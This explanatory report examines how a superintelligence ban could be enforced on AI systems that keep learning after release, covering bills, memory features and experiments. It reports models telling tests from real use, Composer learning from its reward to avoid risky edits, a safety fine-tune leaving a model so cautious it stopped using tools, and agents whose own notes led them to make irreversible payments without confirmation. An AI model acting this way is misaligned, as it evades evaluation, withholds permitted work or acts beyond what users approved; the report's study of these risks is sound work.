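# Applying a superintelligence ban to AI systems that keep learning after release

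## What a superintelligence ban would forbid, and why it assumes a fixed model

A superintelligence ban is a proposed law or treaty that would stop anyone from building artificial intelligence far more capable than people. The proposals so far are petitions, bills and draft treaties, and they usually assume that the public will use the same system that testers examined. But some AI systems keep learning from experience after release, which researchers call continual learning. Whoever enforces a ban would then have to determine whether the system in use is still the one that passed the test.

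### The Statement on Superintelligence

Later drafters quote the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology. The institute published it on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg Government covered it in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Statement's website has since recorded more than 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of which came through the campaign group Ekō.

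The one-sentence Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold: a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong support from the public. It does not specify which body would declare a consensus, what share of scientists would amount to one, or what vote or poll would measure public support.

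In practice, the Statement would be a ban until both conditions held, because nobody could lawfully develop superintelligence before then. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, argued that it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in the institute's account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin, 2026). His remark fairly describes the motive.

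A short context paragraph above the Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In Hardin's account the phrase is "most cognitive tasks", a lower bar. A system that beat every human at most things but failed badly at a few would count under the second wording but perhaps not under the first. This ambiguity is acceptable in a petition but not in a law that prosecutors would have to enforce.

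By September 2026 legislators in two countries had turned the idea into bills. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced theirs on 3 September in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI, and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. Five days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to back it, but the government refused, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Ministers were still open to narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The British bill's chances are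 poor because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, bills from individual members very rarely become law. At the start of December Sanders and Casar were still pressing for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was proposing legislation that would only slow development.

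### How a developer makes a model

What such a law could measure depends on how companies build AI, and the vocabulary is worth having in full.

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another through connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength. Together, the weights determine what the network produces for a given input. Training is the automated process that sets them. The network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network acquires abilities that no engineer programmed.

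The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into two stages, both of which change the weights. In pre-training, a developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model. They may train it further on a narrower set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an automatic signal rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

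Using a trained model is called inference, and it is separate from training. During inference, the model receives a context, which is the text and data it can take into account within one session, such as the user's question, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Context affects the answers a great deal. For example, someone who mentions a nut allergy at the start of a session will get recipes without nuts. But in an ordinary model, the context does not change the weights, so the next session starts with the same weights and an empty context.

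The product people use is an AI system, which developers build by combining a model with other components, such as web access, tools for carrying out tasks and filters that block harmful requests. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system. Deployment means making a system available for its intended use, whether to the public, to private customers or only to the developer's own staff. Release strictly means giving other people access to the model itself, either as a download or through an online interface, but people also use the word for deployment to the public.

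Before releasing a model, developers and sometimes government institutes run pre-deployment evaluations to test what it can do and how it tends to behave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives an example involving biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the central steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their rate of success. Some developers have published safety frameworks in which they name dangerous capabilities in advance and explain how test results will affect their decisions to develop or deploy a model. A ban would replace these voluntary limits with a legal one.

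### Two ways to tell who is breaking a ban

Enforcing the ban requires a test that separates lawful systems from unlawful ones. Drafters can use a capability test, which directly measures what a system can do, or a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and tends to rise with capability. The usual proxy is the amount of computation used in training.

Both 2026 bills define superintelligence by capability, but they set quite different thresholds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is far broader than the Statement's, which requires a system to outperform all humans on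 essentially all tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops at December 2025, already describes leading systems as matching or exceeding experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. Read literally, the American definition might therefore cover products that people already use, depending largely on how a regulator interpreted "broad".

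The British definition is based on national security rather than human performance. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, the campaign group behind Sobel's bill, defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Since nobody can test for that by letting a system try, the draft adds a list of "precursor skills" that testers can examine separately: breaking into computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction. Improvement in these skills would be a warning that a system was close to meeting the definition.

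Capability tests measure the thing that people are afraid of, but they can detect a superintelligence only after somebody has built it, when a ban on building it has already been broken. The tests could also miss dangerous capabilities because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. In a November 2026 study from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

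Proxies avoid some of this, because a regulator can estimate the computation in a planned training run before it begins and check the estimate by monitoring the chips, without relying on tests that the finished model might cheat on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. But computation is only loosely linked to capability, and the link keeps shifting because the same amount of computation yields a more capable model as training methods improve.

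Other proxies have the same problem in different forms. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pre-training (lower is better). Each company would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives the company's own loss figures and describes loss as an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with identical loss could differ a good deal in what they can do.

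A law can use both kinds of test. ControlAI's draft defines the offence by capability and also provides for monitoring of computing power, with major suppliers keeping a register of who receives it and for what purpose. But the count of training computation stops when training ends, and a capability test describes only the version tested. A regulator can use either measurement to judge the system in public use only if something connects the version measured to the versions in use over the following months.

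### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a language model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The ban's assumption of a fixed model comes from the freezing step, which is easy to overlook.

For example, a company might train a programming assistant on a large collection of code up to some cutoff date. It then freezes the model, which means it stops adjusting the weights and saves the result. Evaluators examine this saved copy. They might ask it to write malicious software, or check whether its code is secure. If the results are acceptable, the company deploys the same copy, and programmers work with it for months. The model makes the same mistake in March that it made in January, however many times they correct it, because their corrections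 don't change the weights.

Because the model is frozen, users run the same system that the evaluators tested. If the evaluators correctly found that the saved copy fell below the legal line, the copies in use are below it too, and no one needs to test again. A certificate, meaning an authority's finding from tests that a system is on the permitted side of a ban, can rest on this reasoning for as long as that model stays in service. Freezing does not make the original test accurate, however, and any capability the evaluators missed in the saved copy also goes undetected in every copy that users run.

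Companies do replace frozen models. A company may collect feedback from users, train a new version on it, and put that version through the same sequence. These updates happen in separate, controlled steps, and each gives evaluators a new fixed model to examine. The arrangement requires some trust, because outsiders have little means of checking how often a company updates a model or whether today's model is the same as yesterday's. The developer may also still be changing the filters and tools around the model while evaluators test a fixed copy of it.

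A released model is completely identical to the one evaluators tested only if its weights stay the same and each session starts with nothing carried over from earlier ones. A model that meets both conditions is frozen. Its state, meaning everything that determines how it will respond at a given moment, is the same at the start of every session as it was at the start of the evaluators' first one.

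Continual learning removes that guarantee. The system adapts automatically to its experience after release, whether it stores the results in its context, in an external memory or in its weights. The evaluators examine M, but users then interact with a series of later states, M′, M″ and so on, each developed from the one before. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts it, the evaluators "evaluated a product, but users consume a process". Under a superintelligence ban, a certificate that M is "not superintelligent" may be correct, but six months later it still describes only M, while the system in use has a different state that no one has tested.

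## Where a deployed system stores what it learns

A deployed system can store what it learns in its context, its external memory or its weights. The location determines whether a person can read what was learned, whether anyone can delete it, and whether it affects one user or all of them. A regulator who found that a certified system had changed would need to know where the change was stored before deciding how to respond.

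### Four levels and one formula

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) sorts AI systems by what changes with experience. It calls a system frozen if nothing changes, and distinguishes three levels of continual learning above that.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Whose system changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | Nobody's |
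| In-context | The context | Until the session ends | Normally one user's |
| Storage-based | An external memory, which the system reads back into its context | Across sessions | One user's, or that of everyone who shares the memory |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's components connect | Across sessions | One user's copy, or a model that all users share |

A system can learn on several levels at once. For example, a chatbot with a memory keeps what it learns in its context during a conversation and in storage between conversations.

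Pacchiardi and colleagues use "frozen" more strictly than usual, for a system that treats every query as if it were the first. They put a chatbot that starts every session afresh on the in-context level, because its tenth answer in a session still depends on the nine exchanges before it.

One piece of notation covers all four levels. Let z be the system's state at a given moment. An input x arrives, such as a user's question, and the system produces an output y. It draws that output at random from a probability distribution, p(· | z, x), where the dot stands for any output the system could produce and the bar means "given". The probabilities therefore depend on both the question and the state. The environment then supplies some feedback r, perhaps a correction from the user or an error message from a program. Finally the update rule, which we can write as U, turns all of this into a new state:

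z′ = U(z, x, y, r)

The system processes the next input using z′ instead of z, so the same question can now have a different distribution of answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues label each state by session and turn, so z(3,5) is the state after the fifth turn of the third session. In a frozen system, z(s,t) equals z(0,0) for every session s and turn t, because the update rule always returns the state it started with.

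The state has three main parts, the context c, the external memory m and the weights w, so we can also write z = (c, m, w). In-context learning changes c, storage-based learning changes m, and parameter-based learning usually changes w.

Because output is sampled at random, a frozen model can answer the same question differently in January and in June. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned. An inspector would have to ask the question many times on each date and compare the spread of answers.

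A system's outputs also affect its later inputs. Users react to what it has just written, and an agent (a system that acts through tools such as a web browser) selects some of its own inputs, for example by choosing which page to open next. Two instances of one product can start out identical and become different because they interact with different people and tasks, and each early difference affects the inputs they receive later.

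### Learning within a long session

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a program keeps crashing. The agent opens a file and runs the program, and the file's text and the error message enter its context. The programmer then tells it to leave the database settings alone, which also enters the context. The model computes each later output from all of this material. By the fortieth turn, the agent works as though it knew the project, and it would answer the programmer's opening question quite differently, even though its weights have not changed.

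A context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, eventually fills up. Developers have made these windows much larger, and some systems also compress what is in them. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which writes summaries for itself during long sessions to preserve some of the content. An instruction from the first hour then affects the fifth hour only if a summary includes it, so the model's own writing is part of the update rule.

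Learning held in the context is the easiest of the three kinds to inspect and undo. The context is mostly ordinary text, so a person with access to the whole record can read it. Loading a saved record into the same model restores the state, and ending the session erases the learning. The learning also normally stays with one user. However, erasure at the end of a session is a weaker limit for an agent that works for days than for a chatbot that answers three questions.

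### How ChatGPT's memory works

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024. In the first version, ChatGPT wrote a note during a conversation when it got a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It carried these notes into later chats, but it missed most of what users didn't ask it to remember, and the notes went out of date.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process called dreaming, which the company added to ChatGPT in April 2025. The company began releasing a more capable version in June 2026. The process combines many past conversations into a single memory, including details that users mentioned only in passing. In a later session, ChatGPT looks for whatever seems relevant and uses it in the answer. For example, a user who has discussed their underwater camera can ask what to buy for "my photography setup" and get advice for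 that camera.

Dreaming also revises old entries. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This can happen without the user typing anything, so the state can change between sessions, and the results of a test on Monday evening may not apply to the system that the same person opens on Tuesday.

Users can read only some of this memory. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary that users see is high-level and may leave out details that affect answers. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources under a reply, such as an old chat or a connected email, but this list may also be incomplete.

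Removing a fact from ChatGPT's memory takes more work than closing a session. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the source in place. A user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up and any file that contains it, then disconnect any app that holds it. Deleting the chat alone can leave the saved memory behind. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Some plans offer a version history for saved memories, which is closer to a rollback.

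Each account has its own memory, so dreaming for one user doesn't alter another's chatbot. Users can also choose the "Unpersonalized" setting in a temporary chat, which stops ChatGPT from using existing memories for personalisation or creating new ones. An evaluator who tested only in that mode would not be testing the system that people with a year of memories use.

### Notes and skills that agents write

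Agents can keep memories about their work as well as about their users. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a service in which an agent's memory consists of files. Claude reads and edits these files with the same command-line tools it uses for other tasks. Businesses get audit logs of the changes, and several agents can share one store of files with different levels of access. If an agent in one department records a better way to process invoices, an agent elsewhere can follow it the same afternoon without any change to either agent's weights.

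As agents write more notes, duplicates and contradictions pile up. Anthropic's process for cleaning them up is also called dreaming. A dream reads an existing memory store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, stale entries replaced and new observations added. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Dreams* explains that the process never modifies the original store, so a customer who dislikes the result can discard it. This is a good design for a regulator, because someone can compare the memory before and after each update. But customers can choose to let the new memory take effect automatically instead of having a person review it first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

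Some agents write instructions for themselves as well as notes. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* is open-source software that turns a language model into an agent on the user's own computer. When Hermes completes a difficult task using a method that seems new enough to keep, it may offer to save the method as a skill, a file of reusable instructions. A user can also ask for a skill, for instance after working out how to put a website online. When a similar task comes up in a later session, Hermes loads the file into the model's context and the model follows the instructions. A person can open the file, correct it, copy it to a colleague or delete it.

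Hermes works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other providers. A user could therefore build a library of skills with one company's model, then switch to another's, and the new model could use the old one's methods from its first session. Even if both models held certificates, the authority that issued them might never have examined the library. The model developers might not know it existed, since the files are stored on the user's machine.

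Stored information can also let a system do more without making it more skilful. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from the facts it holds, such as a password-like key to an online service, and from its "affordances", the tools and permissions available to it. An agent that has saved such a key in its notes can enter a service it could not access before. Under a ban like ControlAI's draft, which tests whether a system could neutralise the police or the armed forces, stored keys could matter as much as skill.

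### Changing the weights in use

The clearest commercial example of learning in the weights comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and Wilf-Townsend reports that the company updates it several times a day. Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the update cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

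Cursor's training cycle begins with a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, that is already in public use. The editor records how people respond to the checkpoint's work, for instance whether they keep an edit or write back to complain. Cursor's software extracts reward signals from billions of tokens of these interactions (a token is a word or piece of a word). A training algorithm then calculates how to adjust all the weights so that well-received behaviour becomes more likely. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests and, if the results are good, deploys it and starts collecting responses to it. The cycle takes about five hours.

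The speed matters because feedback is most useful when it concerns the model that the algorithm is about to adjust. Training on data from a much older version is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Engineers can't read the new weights to see what Composer has learned from its users, so they have to infer it from its behaviour. At one stage, Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits. They traced this to the reward, which didn't penalise the model for code it didn't write, so it had learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. They then changed the reward. If the same lesson had been stored in a skill file, staff could have read it there as a sentence about asking questions first.

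A company can easily roll a model back if it has kept the earlier checkpoint, but this removes everything the model has learned since, including what was useful. Removing a single lesson is far harder, because training spreads its effects across the same weights that store everything else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that researchers do not know how to remove one reliably. A bad lesson in Composer's shared weights also reaches every user of that checkpoint. Cursor was only exploring versions for particular organisations when Jackson and colleagues described the method.

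Researchers are working on methods with shorter loops than Cursor's. In SEAL, which a team at MIT proposed in 2025, a model that receives a new document writes training examples from it and sometimes chooses the training settings. The algorithm then trains the model on those examples, so the content stays in the weights after the document has left the context. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing the examples that help most.

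Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal by Ali Behrouz and colleagues that treats a network as a set of learning processes running at different speeds. Some parts change quickly as new text arrives, while others change slowly and hold longer-lasting knowledge. The boundary between context and weights is less clear in a design like this, because some of the weights act as short-term memory.

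Wilf-Townsend points out that if continual learning gave each user a separate copy of the model, there would be at least as many models as users. The copies might be stored on the developer's servers, where an inspector could in principle find them all, or on users' own computers, where the developer might be unable to read or restore them.

### Whether memory counts as learning

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as continual learning. Fazl Barez, who wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 article on evaluation, reserves the term for changes to the weights. He argues that when ChatGPT recalls a user's name or reads a file, it is looking something up, and the model itself stays the same. He says the same of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into its context. He points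 out that someone can delete a harmful document, but if the harmful pattern is in the weights, someone has to find and alter the right numbers.

A few months later Barez co-wrote a paper with Pacchiardi and colleagues that uses the broader definition, which also counts in-context and storage-based learning. Barez's distinction in the January article was about repair, and it is sound because the methods for undoing a change differ between a file and a set of weights. The later paper is about whether a system's behaviour still matches what evaluators saw, and a memory file can alter behaviour while the weights stay fixed.

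A statute that simply banned continual learning in deployed systems would have very different effects under the two definitions, and I doubt that many drafters would want either result. Under the narrow definition, ChatGPT's memory would be lawful, and so would a Hermes library of ten thousand skills, however much the library added to what the agent could do. The broad definition would outlaw almost every chatbot, since even a model with no memory adapts when a user corrects it halfway through a conversation.

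The broad definition is still the better starting point for a certificate, because the certificate is supposed to describe the system in use, and that system's behavior depends on its whole state. An authority could record which parts of the state its testers examined, for example the weights and an empty memory, and set different duties for changes to each part. It might require nothing for ordinary sessions, logs for shared memories and new tests for new weights. A rule about weights alone would make sense only if memories and skills could add little ability, which experiments would have to establish.

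### New versions, fine-tuning and Cursor's five-hour cycle

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude two familiar kinds of change from continual learning. A developer may release a new version, or a user may fine-tune a model by training it further on examples they have chosen, such as a law firm's past contracts. Both can change the weights substantially, but somebody decides to make each change, whereas a continual learner adapts automatically as experience comes in.

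The distinction works well for a developer that releases a new model twice a year, but less well for Cursor. As with a conventional new version, each Composer checkpoint has fixed weights while people use it, and the company trains a separate copy and tests the result before deploying it. But Composer learns from live users through a standing process that repeats every few hours, without anyone having to choose what to teach it each time. Barez's own example of continual learning is an imaginary coding assistant whose weights update when programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Composer's cycle does much the same, but in batches and with a test before each deployment.

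It seems most accurate to call each checkpoint frozen and the service as a whole a continual learner. A law that regulated only checkpoints would treat each one as a new product. With a new checkpoint every five hours, that would be more than 1,700 products a year, and even a one-day certification test would still be running when the next checkpoint came out. If the law instead regulated only the service, it could treat all the checkpoints as one product and never require a second test.

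Still, Cursor's arrangement gives a regulator a fixed set of weights to examine and a chance to stop the release before deployment if the results are bad. A system that learns from every message would not. Cursor checks for regressions, meaning signs that the new version has become worse. A superintelligence ban would also need a test for whether the new version has become too capable.

Deliberate fine-tuning has a similar loophole. A user who fine-tunes a downloadable model once, on a chosen set of documents, falls outside the definition. But the same user could write a short program that fine-tunes the model every night on that day's conversations. Each night's training might look like an ordinary user's act, but the repeated training creates a system that adapts automatically to experience. A workable rule would have to take into account whether the process repeats by itself, as well as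 who started it.

Some products also use the same experience in two ways. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the relevant setting is on. A conversation can therefore affect one person's ChatGPT through memory and later affect everyone's through the training of a new model. Under Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition, the first effect is continual learning and the second is a version release.

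### What developers offer in late 2026

By late 2026, in-context learning is part of nearly every chatbot and agent, and storage-based learning has become an ordinary product feature. OpenAI designed its June update for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. It began with paying users in the United States and planned to reach other countries and free accounts over the following weeks. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in enterprise workspaces set up for regulated industries, the improved memory is off unless an administrator enables it. Anthropic introduced file-based memory for its managed agents in April 2026 and released dreaming as a research preview in May.

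Learning in the weights is much rarer. The main documented case is Cursor's models, which specialise in code. In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. In May 2026 Pacchiardi and colleagues described changes to weights after deployment as "under research". No leading developer appears to have announced such a model between then and early December, but a company could start updating weights from live use without saying so, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

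One technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to overwrite old knowledge as they learn something new. Developers have strong commercial reasons to overcome it. A frozen coding model does not know about software released after its training, and it can pick up a team's habits only through notes or context. In January Barez thought that continual learning at scale was still "pretty far by AI timelines" for the most advanced models, though that may not mean many years in a field that moves this quickly. For now, an inspector examining what a typical chatbot had learned from its users since release would mostly find text.

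## How far ability and behaviour move after release

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents that kept notes, lessons or transcripts from earlier work became faster and moderately more successful at similar tasks. Their behaviour changed much more than their ability. One model almost never took a risky action without checking first, but it did in most trials after reading its own note about a harmless chore.

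A superintelligence ban depends mainly on a system's capability, but its propensity (what it tends to do) also matters. The criteria in the draft behind the British bill include skills that a system can use without meaningful human direction, and an agent that has stopped asking for permission is closer to that description.

Most of the researchers ran a model on the same set of tasks twice, with and without the state it had accumulated, and compared the results. The weights stayed fixed, so any difference came from the context or the external memory.

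### How much memory raises performance

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave web-browsing agents a memory of lessons from their own work. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The agent then writes a few short lessons about what worked or went wrong. For each new task, the software adds the most relevant lessons to the agent's instructions.

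The team tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Model | No memory | With ReasoningBank | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 | 4.6 |

Flash, the smaller and cheaper Gemini model, beat Pro when only Flash had memory. A regulator who had tested both models without memory would have ranked Pro higher.

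The effect depended on the form of the memory. Flash gained only 1.6 points from stored records of whole past tasks, and Claude did slightly worse with a rival method that saved only successful routines than with no memory. Even with the basic ReasoningBank method, no model completed more than 14% of tasks that spanned several websites.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) presents tasks that an agent can do well only by learning as it works. In one of them, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The table names are deliberately obscure, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks cover software engineering, radio monitoring, epidemiology, sales forecasting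 and poker.

Asawa and colleagues measure learning as a share of the available room for improvement:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

If an agent scores 0.4 out of 1 without memory, a gain of 25% would close a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, raising its score to 0.55.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, reached 25.4%. Keeping the whole history was the simplest method tested, and purpose-built memory usually did worse. In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), for example, an agent keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each task. With GPT-5.4, ACE gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system in the comparison. The same model gained 20.1% from its plain history at less than a third of the cost.

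These averages combine very different results across tasks. The best system learned quickly in sales forecasting and built a good map of the radio channels. It learned almost nothing in poker, software engineering or epidemiology, where correlations in the data seem to have misled every system. Agents also stuck to early mistakes after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

### Practice at AI research

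Practice would matter most to a ban if it made systems better at AI research, because they could then help build more capable successors. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested this on a small scale. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, and another started fresh every time.

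Experience helped the agents mostly early on. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies' best solutions scored 24.0 points higher on average than the fresh copies', on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the fresh copies had nearly caught up, and the gap was 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted clearly better final answers with experience, by 7.6 points. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, did slightly worse with it.

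Most of the advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner, which Kimi K3 did by about nine minutes. Some agents' first solutions were also better. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent kept any advantage. The agents had learned how to start on this kind of problem, but there was no sign that they had become better at improving a solution.

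In a further test, Qin and colleagues replaced the continuous session with summary cards that the agents had written about earlier experiments. Some agents received cards from related problems and others from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved final results about as much as the related ones. So memory may help for reasons other than the particular knowledge it contains.

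The head start did not level off as the agents worked through more problems. On the artificial datasets, four of the five agents had a larger head start on every later problem than on the first. Each series had at most five problems, too few to show whether the head start would eventually level off, and Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once.

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is much longer. Agents work through 120 professional tasks in a fixed order, each with five connected assignments, and keep their notes and skills throughout. An agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 47.67% of assignments when it had feedback and a second attempt. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The team acknowledges that it did not run a matching agent that lost its notes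 before each task, so nobody can tell how much of that score came from learning.

### Weight updates and forgetting

There is less evidence on learning in the weights. Asawa and colleagues did not test such methods, and the clearest early results come from small models. In tests of SEAL, the MIT method in which a model writes its own training examples, researchers trained a model of about seven billion weights on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the passages. It answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But its accuracy on earlier passages declined with successive updates.

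Training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have known about since 1989. Developers reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training or by freezing most of the network and training a small added part.

A narrow update can also change performance on tasks it was not meant to affect. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) describes fine-tuning a small open model on nearly 19,000 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. The model became safer, but its score on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%. It had become so cautious that it largely stopped calling tools. The model may still have had the skill. If so, a capability test would understate what it could do if later training made it less cautious.

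Systems that store what they learn as text have a milder version of the problem. Asawa and colleagues measured an agent's gains under stable conditions separately from its gains just after conditions changed. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its plain history did well in stable conditions but kept almost no advantage when the environment switched, even though some of what they had learned still applied. Unlike forgetting in the weights, this loss leaves the underlying model intact, so a fresh session restores its original abilities.

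### What the gains mean for a ban

None of these experiments shows a system reaching superintelligence by learning. The gains are mostly narrow. An agent learns a website, a database or a way to start on a type of problem, and the benefit shrinks when the task changes or when a fresh agent has time to catch up.

They do show that memory can raise scores roughly as much as switching to a better model. With memory, Flash overtook Pro on WebArena. In the AI research tests, experience lifted Sonnet 4.6 from 70.3 to about 78 points, close to the 79.9 Opus 5 scored starting fresh on each problem. A gain of this size could take a system over a legal limit if it were just below, but would make no difference if it were far below.

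Stronger models gained less in the AI research tests, but they also had less room to improve on these tasks, so the result may not mean that learning from memory helps less as models improve. The experiments also don't set an upper limit on what months of use could add, because the controlled comparisons cover a few dozen to a few hundred tasks at most, with fixed weights. Learning after release seems to have added modest amounts of ability so far, and nobody appears to have measured how much it adds over the time that companies keep products in service.

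### Harmless notes that lead to dangerous actions

The changes in propensity are larger and need much less experience. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

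The researchers then loaded the note into a new session and gave the agent a task with much higher stakes. In one case it had to process a payment run of $1.2 million, and a check would have shown that the destination account was unverified. Across 300 such scenarios, they counted how often an agent took an irreversible action without asking the user or running the check.

Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did this less than 1% of the time. When the models had their own notes, Sonnet did it in 66% to 81% of trials, depending on the type of scenario, and Opus in 35% to 58%. The chores had all involved code, but the notes affected everyday tasks about as much as coding. The notes also led agents to skip safety checks that would not have bothered the user.

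The problem often starts when the agent writes the note. The note is too broad if it covers any situation where the lesson from the original interaction is not appropriate. Suppose it is right to act without asking only in the original context. If the note states that limit, an agent that follows it will do no harm. If the note leaves out the context, the agent will also act without asking in every other situation, and its rate of harmful actions will rise from zero to the probability that a new situation differs from the original one.

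A model rated 599 of the notes and classed 93% as broader than the user's instruction. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". But agents can also apply an accurate record too widely. When Liang and colleagues supplied the original transcript instead of a note, unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%. Rewriting every note to match what the user said would therefore solve only part of the problem.

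Other harmless exchanges affected the agents' judgement. After users described being hurt by feedback that had missed their mistakes, Opus 4.7 wrote notes about being rigorous. It then found faults in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect, making agents more likely to prefer a user's weaker poem.

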